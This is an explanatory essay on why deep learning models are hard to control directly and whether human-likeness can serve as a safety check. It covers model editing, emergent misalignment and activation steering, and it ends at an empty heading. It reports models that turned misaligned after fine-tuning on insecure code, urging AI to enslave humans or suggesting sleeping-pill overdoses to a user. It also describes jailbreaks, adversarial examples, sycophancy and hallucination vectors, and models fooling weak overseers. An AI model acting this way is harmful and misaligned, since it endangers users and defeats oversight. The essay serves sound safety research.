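# Why deep learning models resist direct control, and whether similarity to human judgement can serve as a safety check

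## How deep learning models are made, and what the argument about them says

Deep learning is a method of making computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing out their rules. It underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that recognise images, generate video or predict the structure of proteins. Developers can usually show that these models work but usually cannot explain how, so it is hard to predict what a model will do in an untested situation. One proposed way around this problem is to compare models with people, and to trust a model more if it makes the same judgements, and even the same mistakes, as people do.

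### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic carried out by layers of small units called neurons, which were loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its own set of weights, adds up the results, makes a simple adjustment to the total, and passes it on. The weights are fixed once training is over, but each new picture or sentence produces a new set of activations, which are the numbers flowing through the network.

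In the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) explains training through the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The task is to find a function that turns these numbers into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The developer picks the general form of the function (the architecture), collects pictures that people have labelled, and defines a loss, a single score that gets larger the further the outputs are from the labels. Training is a search for weights, the function's adjustable numbers, that make the loss small. Hanada points out that fitting a straight line through points on a graph is the same idea, with far fewer numbers to adjust. The developer also keeps some pictures out of training as a test, because a network could memorise every training picture and still fail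 on a new one.

The usual search method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out a slope: how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly and all the others stayed put. It then moves every weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \text{step size} \times \text{slope}$$

A toy network with a single weight of 0.3 multiplies an input of 2 to give an output of 0.6. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.46, the output becomes 0.92, and the error falls to about 0.006. Nobody decided that 0.46 was a good value or that it should mean anything. Training a large language model repeats this procedure many times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

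A trained network can have a recognisable structure. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Researchers call such patterns features. The network learns them during training, without programmers writing them in. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated features, a mixing called superposition.

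In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, sets a model's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the position of each leaf. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but don't directly specify what it learns.

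### Pre-training and post-training

Language models go through this process in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can also pre-train models that work with images or sound on large collections of examples.

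The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. The output contains the right answer, but only as part of the sort of text that might follow such a phrase on the web.

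Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning continues training on example requests with suitable replies, which teaches the model the format of a conversation. Preference fine-tuning uses people's opinions of the model's answers. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model for correct answers in areas where a computer can check them, such as mathematics or programming.

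Preference fine-tuning matters most here, because it is where human judgement enters the training. People cannot rate the huge number of answers that training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score so that the gap between the two scores predicts the raters' choice. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers and $r$ is the score:

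$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and if the first answer scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Once the reward model predicts the comparisons well enough, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

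So human opinion reaches the language model indirectly, through the reward model, which is also a neural network whose weights nobody chose. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Lambert notes that both the proxy and the noisy data behind it make this stage more complex than instruction tuning. The raters see only the answers, not the computation that produced them.

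### Inputs that training did not prepare a model for

A good test score is evidence of how well a model handles inputs that resemble the test. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or rare in training or testing. For a network trained to name objects in ordinary photographs, a stylised picture is one example. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with people on a collection of such stylised and corrupted images.

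An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake a person would not. An attacker can make one by adapting gradient descent. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the slope of the loss for each of the 30,000 numbers in a cat picture, and changes every number slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, but a network that had correctly classified the picture as a cat may now classify it as a dog.

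Both problems can also affect self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making these cars safer, warns that a single network connecting a car's sensors directly to its controls may behave unpredictably in scenarios missing from its training data or under adversarial attack. Resemblance to people looks most attractive as a safety property in these same cases, because a person can usually recognise a stylised cat and is not fooled by a change too small to see.

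### Two senses of "black box"

People on both sides of this debate use the term "black box", but they often mean different things by it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it to describe a level of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the slopes that gradient descent uses, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

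The other meaning concerns understanding. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that its documentation suggests it is not too complicated to understand. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts just as accurately. A language model whose weights are free to download is the opposite case, since anyone can inspect the weights but nobody can say what most of them do.

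*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But people do not know which algorithm its multiplications and additions carry out, because that algorithm took shape during training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves but do not understand the trained network.

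Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, shows how much the two meanings of "black box" can differ. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had called neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them. Byrnes agrees that developers have this access. But he thinks that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could explain the fault fairly quickly. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the essay, expected good tools for such questions about models within a decade. Byrnes would like everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". The argument for judging models by their likeness to people relies only on the second meaning of "black box", in which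 it is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand, even when they can inspect every number in it.

### The argument, step by step

Xu and colleagues argue that modern AI systems are hard to interpret directly because of their scale and complexity, so people need other ways to establish trust in them. Good measures of how similarly machines and humans process information may provide one. With its unstated premises included, the argument has five steps, and people dispute each one.

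1. **Large neural networks are black boxes.** Rudin replies that for high-stakes decisions this is usually avoidable, because people can build models they understand from the start, often with no loss of accuracy.
2. **So developers cannot control them directly**, by deliberately setting weights or activations instead of training on examples or scores. Pope and Belrose think access to the internals already makes AI far easier to control than people are, and Amodei describes turning up a single feature by hand, which left a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge.
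3. **So people must judge a model's safety indirectly, from how it compares with something they trust.** Barez and colleagues want examiners to study the mechanisms inside the model as well.
4. **The best standard available is human judgement.** *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that researchers who want models to match human values rarely define what those values are.
5. **So similarity to human judgement is evidence of safety.** Barez and colleagues object that two models can give identical answers by radically different computations, one of them sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

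The steps are not equally strong. The third does not follow from the second alone, since people might still be able to examine the inside of a model that nobody can adjust by hand. The fourth has some intuitive appeal. Xu and colleagues imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Most people would rather rely on the first. But resembling people does not make a system right. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes human-like from human-level intelligence, and notes that a system that makes human-like errors may count as human-like even if its overall accuracy is lower.

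The argument depends most on its fifth step. A match with human judgement is evidence of safety as long as safe models are more likely to show it than unsafe ones, even if some human-like models are unsafe. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely safe models are to match. Suppose every safe model would pass a test of similarity. If half of the unsafe models would pass too, a pass doubles the odds that a model is safe. If nine in ten of the unsafe models would pass, the odds rise by only a ninth. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths support the assumption that safe models would pass. They argue that a model needs human-like internal representations to share human values. If so, failing the test would be a strong sign that a model is unsafe. But unsafe models could have such representations too, and the claim leaves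 open how many of them would pass.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The literature uses the word "alignment" for two different things, which makes the argument harder to follow. The first is similarity to humans. "Representational alignment" is how closely a model's internal representation of which things are alike matches people's, and "behavioural alignment" is often how closely its answers and errors match theirs. The second is having the goals that people intended. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes the second, in practice, as encoding people's preferences in a reward function and then training the model to score highly on it.

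Both senses of "alignment" can appear in a single sentence. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, and Xu and colleagues present their measures of shared errors as the start of "a new approach to value alignment". These are empirical claims and could be false, although the shared term can make them sound almost true by definition. A model might sort pictures as people do and still pursue an aim that no one gave it, or represent the world very differently from people and still do exactly what its developers wanted. The dispute is over whether representational alignment is evidence of value alignment.

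## Why developers cannot set a model's behaviour by hand

The most obvious obstacle to direct control is a model's size. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model studied in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), has 397 billion weights. Someone reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 12,600 years to read them all.

Although a computer can scan the same weights in minutes, they are hard to interpret because a single weight means almost nothing on its own. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compares a network's memory to a brain's, where the first digit of a phone number is probably spread over many synapses rather than held in one well-defined place. Dean Pomerleau, then a robotics student, ran into this problem in 1991, when he trained a small network to steer a Humvee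 by watching him drive, and the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He found the cause only after testing the network on many different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to work out where the road went, and this method failed at the bridge.

Setting behaviour by hand therefore requires a larger unit than the weight, and features are the obvious candidate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, to one middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features. Reading one feature a second would take 24 days for that layer. That is far less than the 12,600 years needed to read the weights, but features interfere with one another.

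### Features that share the same space

A network usually has more features than a layer has neurons, so it gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations. These directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. This is called superposition, and a simple example is three features in two dimensions.

Suppose the features stand for "this text is in French", "this text is about chess" and "this text describes a fraud". The network spaces their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. To read off how strongly a feature is present, it multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Now a developer pushes the activations one unit along the French direction, $f$. With $c$ for chess and $d$ for fraud, the readouts change by

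$$f \cdot f = 1, \qquad f \cdot c = f \cdot d = \cos 120^\circ = -0.5$$

The push raises French by 1, as intended, and lowers chess and fraud by 0.5 each. The developer could choose a different push that leaves chess unchanged, but raising French by 1 would then lower fraud by 1. The three directions add up to zero, so the three changes from any push must also add up to zero.

This arrangement usually works because features seldom occur together. When only French is present, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a common operation inside networks removes the errors by replacing negative numbers with zero. This correction fails when two features are active at once. If chess already reads 1 and the developer adds one unit of French, French rises to only 0.5 and chess drops to 0.5.

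Real models have many more dimensions. Qwen3-235B, another model Costa and Vicente examined, has 4,096 numbers in its activations at each layer for each fragment of text. Two directions picked at random in a space that size typically overlap by about 1/64, so a push of 1 would move an unrelated readout by about 0.016 instead of 0.5. One such disturbance hardly matters, but the disturbances could matter when a model has millions of features, some of them much closer together than chance would put them, or when a developer makes many changes in a row.

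### Backups, and goals that nobody can translate

Superposition makes a change to a network spread too far, but redundancy can also make a change do too little. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later part adds 2 points only if the earlier one has failed. Switching off the earlier part lowers the score by just 1 point, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the earlier part doesn't do much.

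In 2022 researchers found backups of this kind in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When they disabled the parts that normally supplied a person's name at the end of a sentence, other parts took over much of the job. To expose a backup, an experimenter has to switch off the main part and its backup at once, and a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to try. Some functions may have more than one backup.

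A developer who understood all this would still need to know which weight values correspond to "do not deceive users". No known formula converts a sentence like that into numbers. Gradient descent doesn't provide one, since it works from examples or scores.

Developers setting a model's weights by hand would also need a formal definition of the behaviour they want. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that deception and power-seeking both depend on the idea of intention, which is easy to grasp but very hard to define formally. Training can partly avoid this problem, because people can often recognise an honest answer without being able to define honesty.

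### Editing one fact at a time

Facts should be the easiest part of a model's behaviour to set by hand, because a fact has an exact right answer. Model editing is a family of methods for changing a model's output about one fact without retraining the model. It is the closest researchers have come to controlling the weights directly.

ROME, a well-known method from 2022, starts by looking for the fact. Researchers garble the name in a question so that the model gets the answer wrong. Then they restore the original activations one place at a time and see which restoration brings the right answer back. Next they alter the weights in a layer at that place. To teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, they add a correction $u$ that switches on when the incoming activations $x$ point along $v$, a direction tuned to Stern's name:

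$$W_{\text{new}}\,x = W x + u\,(v \cdot x)$$

Here $W$ is the layer's original grid of weights. The formula also shows that any other input that overlaps with $v$ receives some of the correction. ROME sets $v$ to keep the overlap with typical inputs small, but it cannot bring every overlap to zero. If 1,000 edits each had a random overlap of 1/64 with an unrelated input, the combined disturbance would be about half as strong as an intended edit, since $\sqrt{1000}/64 \approx 0.49$.

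Even if a search correctly finds where a model stores something, that may not tell a developer what to change. In 2023 researchers tested whether the layer where the search located a fact was also the best layer to edit, and found almost no connection. Edits could succeed in layers where the search had found little sign of the fact.

For several years, published tests of model editing reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) doubted these tests in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard sets, selected those that a model answered wrongly, and used six editing methods to try to correct its answers. When they questioned one of the edited models, Llama-2-7b-chat, in the ordinary way, it answered an average of 38.5% of the selected questions correctly.

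Most of the gap came from two practices in the older tests. Testers gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it was producing the later ones, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. They also cut the output at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the expected "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The older tests would have cut off the continuation and marked the answer correct.

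Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company correcting a working product might. These are their results for Llama-3-8b, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta:

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
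| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

ROME and MEMIT, which search for the fact first, do best with a single edit, but almost none of their edits succeed once many have accumulated. FT-M keeps the most edits but damages almost everything else. It is also the method least like setting weights by hand, since it is a restricted form of ordinary training. GRACE stores its edits in an add-on outside the original weights, which fully protects unrelated answers, but the edited model rarely gives the new answers properly. Across all the methods and the three models Yang and colleagues tested, average success after 1,000 edits was about 10%.

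Those models are small and old, but tests from 2026 found similar problems in newer ones. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports on five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of the five did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their edit success was still 1.00, the maximum, so a developer who checked only the edits would have missed the drop to chance on MMLU.

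A much gentler method left one Qwen model's MMLU score unchanged but did subtler damage. The researchers tested how well the model chose between its memory and passages that contradicted it. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all methods eventually declined over a long run of edits, though they broke down at different points, and that larger edits did worse than small ones. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of models that handle both pictures and text had dropped sharply by 50 edits. At 250 edits, two of the methods had close to zero accuracy on both Qwen models tested.

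*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a more promising result. It introduced new facts inside background stories and trained the model to reason with them. Over five batches of updates, the model's recall of earlier facts declined only modestly, and its MMLU score did not fall. But because this method trains the model on examples, it provides little evidence that developers can edit a model by hand.

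### Narrow training with broad effects

Training also gives developers only coarse control. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning the finished GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or people.

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the resulting model gave disturbing answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested large doses of sleeping pills to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers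 rated the actual results highly surprising.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same requests with secure code as the answers. It showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. In a second control, they kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. That copy showed no misalignment either, although it had learned to produce the same code. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from something the examples implied about the assistant, rather than from the code itself. The number of examples also mattered, as training on 500 different ones produced little misalignment.

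Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that the teaching control can also produce misaligned answers. They repeated it with GPT-4.1 and got almost none on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the reworded questions.

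Other groups have reproduced the main effect under quite different conditions. Wang and colleagues got it from bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They traced it to features that represent malicious characters. Costa and Vicente tested four model families and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

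| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did much more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in every model family. But the secure code also lowered the scores of both Qwen models, so some of their decline came from fine-tuning itself.

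The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how it is measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Both figures are hard to interpret, because Ministral had also lost some general ability and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual design to have much effect.

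Eight models trained on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, but their results on a separate test of discrimination worsened by 0.18. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers under different grading rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A low misalignment rate in these studies may therefore have little to do with harmful content in the training data.

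Researchers also disagree about what the training does. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that it wears away the good behaviour added in post-training, so the model moves back towards its base version. In the Qwen models Giordani studied, the base and misaligned versions gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the normal chatbot version suppressed. But Wang and colleagues found the effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the erosion of safety training can hardly fully explain the effect there.

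Developers can repair the damage, but it's hard to know when the repair is complete. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove all the misalignment that their tests could detect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a recovery after only 40, but then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than their harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

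Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% under the coding format.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to teach models a narrow task without worsening their behaviour elsewhere, by varying the learning schedule. None of the schedules clearly produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

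Training still gives developers some control. In the original experiment, rewording the requests in the training data prevented most of the harm, and any developer could make that kind of change. But Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, after training. A developer who changes one behaviour has to test for other changes, and may not know which ones to test for.

### Difficult or impossible?

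Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that we should expect such trouble because deep networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to each other. Ecosystems, financial markets and traffic are other examples. When a city builds highways to relieve congestion, the extra room can attract more drivers and make the congestion worse.

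Steinhardt identifies two properties of complex systems, emergence and feedback. Emergence means that the behaviour of the whole does not reduce easily to the behaviour of the parts, so nobody can trace a failure to one faulty component. Feedback means that the parts keep influencing each other, so a small change can have a large effect or none. Engineers normally rely on separate modules and spare parts, but in a complex system the modules come to depend on one another, and the spares make it harder to see what any intervention does. Such systems can also acquire goals that none of their members has. For example, an ant colony looks for food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules.

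Doctors can cure infections even though bacteria are on Steinhardt's list of complex adaptive systems, so this argument does not prove that control is impossible. Steinhardt points out that a dose of antibiotics should be high enough to kill all the bacteria, because a low dose breeds resistance. He thinks developers should similarly give a model high-quality oversight from the start, before it has learned to fool weak overseers. He also suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. Both methods control a network through training rather than by hand.

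The comparison is also weaker for a finished network than for a city, because drivers react to a new highway but fixed weights do not react to an edit. A developer can copy the network, alter the copy, run both on the same million inputs and delete the copy if the results are bad, which a central bank cannot do with an economy. The GPT-2 backups did compensate for damage, but they existed before the damage and the researchers were able to find them.

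The comparison fits better during training, because the slope for each weight depends on the other weights. If a developer fixed some weights by hand and continued training, the rest would adjust to them. Steinhardt also points to outside feedback, such as users who keep trying new prompts until one gets past a safeguard.

Readers objected that the argument is partly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand. That seems only half right, since one can look for emergence and feedback without first knowing whether a system is hard to control. Readers also objected that most of the examples describe a single attempt. People who try repeatedly and watch the results learn something each time, and developers can try far more often than city planners can. Steinhardt granted that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but said he expected them later.

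Nobody has shown that setting a real model's weights by hand could not work. The three-feature example proves only that, in two dimensions, no push can raise one readout without changing the other two. With a third dimension, the features could sit at right angles, and a developer could move each one independently. Training regularly finds weights that make real models behave well on most tests, so such weights exist, but developers lack a way to work them out directly.

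That lack could be temporary, and it may matter less for activations than for weights. Wang and colleagues made an ordinary copy of GPT-4o misaligned by turning up a single feature while the model was running. Turning the same feature down in misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour, and neither intervention changed the weights.

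## The case that models can be steered from the inside

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take the opposite view in *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay. They compare training a network with raising a child. Parents and teachers cannot see or adjust a child's synapses, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the reverse of what their parents want. Belrose and Pope argue that if people could observe and change everything in a brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate exactly which synapses to adjust to produce a desired behaviour. Developers can already do this with a neural network. Byrnes agrees that nobody could run gradient descent even on a mouse's brain.

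Developers also decide everything that a model reads or sees, and they can wipe its memory between tests so that it cannot adapt to them. In a comment on Byrnes's reply, Belrose adds that developers can cut a model's reasoning short or go back to an earlier version. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

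Byrnes thinks the argument applies only to systems trained much like the language models of 2023, because an AI that kept learning while in use would change with every experience, which would cast doubt on any earlier experiment. Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in their experiments. Another commenter, Sam Marks, agreed that access to the internals is an advantage, but pointed out that gradient descent moves a model towards whatever scores well. If answers that look good to raters score higher than answers that are good, being able to change every weight does not help.

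Most of what Belrose and Pope describe is training, so even if they are right about all of it, it might still be impossible for a person to set a model's behaviour directly. Steering is better evidence that this is possible.

### How steering works

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one flattering and one plain.
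2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the flattering answers ($h^+$) and for the plain ones ($h^-$), and subtract the second average from the first.
4. While the model answers new questions, add a multiple of this difference to its activations at the same layer.

$$v = \text{average}(h^{+}) - \text{average}(h^{-}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

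The subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as grammar and subject matter. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, with positive values making the model more flattering and negative values making it less so. For example, in a layer with only two neurons, the activations might average (3, 1) for the flattering answers and (1, 2) for the plain ones, which makes $v$ equal to (2, −1). If a new question produces activations of (4, 3), steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ changes them to (3, 3.5).

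The developer also has to choose which layer to steer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested every layer of four models and found that steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Raj computed the direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 900 pairs of answers.

This counts as direct control. The developer needs examples to find $v$, but computes it by subtracting one average from another, without any gradient descent. The weights don't change, so the developer can restore the original model exactly by no longer adding $v$.

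### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

To use this method, a developer must already have a trait in mind. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without one. It is a second, simpler network that someone trains on the first network's activations. Its encoder converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by multiplying each feature's value by that feature's direction and adding up the results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss that training reduces, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version:

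$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

The first part penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once. Because only a few features are available for each input, each feature tends to stand for something people can recognise.

To steer with feature $i$, a developer replaces its value $z_i$ with a chosen value $a$ and rebuilds the activations. The copy is never perfect, so the developer also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Everything else then cancels out, leaving

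$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (a - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. If the feature reads 1 and the developer sets it to 5, the model receives four extra units of that direction. This is the same operation as before, with a direction from the autoencoder instead of from contrasting answers. But the features come without names, and somebody has to work out what each one means, often by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

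### Changing a model's character

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the contrasting-answers method. Given a trait's name and description, the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference in activations as the trait's vector. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

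Anthropic then fine-tuned the models on data that gives them these traits, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, and compared two remedies. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the change in character but also lowered MMLU scores. Combining steering with training worked better. Anthropic added the bad vector during training, which supplied the trait, so gradient descent did not have to build it into the weights. After Anthropic removed the vector, the models behaved well, with little or no loss on MMLU.

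Wang and colleagues found the feature that made GPT-4o misaligned by comparing copies of the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ran the copies on 44 questions, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

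The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others represented sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while turning up a satire feature did cause factual errors. Even in this one model, then, different features produced different kinds of misalignment.

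The result also holds outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment in normal copies to as much as 62% and brought misaligned copies almost back to the normal rate.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used steering to keep chatbots in character as assistants. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and recorded each role's average activations. They subtracted the average across roles from the model's average activations when it behaved as an ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis while helping with code or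 writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether AI is self-aware.

Lu and colleagues corrected the drift with a floor instead of a constant push:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest reading they allow. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, a reading of 7 stays at 7 and a reading of 3 rises to 5. They applied this "activation capping" to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, in this case by telling the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

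This may be the best evidence that steering can make a model safer, because the same floor works against many jailbreaks and mostly leaves ordinary conversations unchanged. But the jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. And the axis does not measure harm itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

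### Steering compared with prompting

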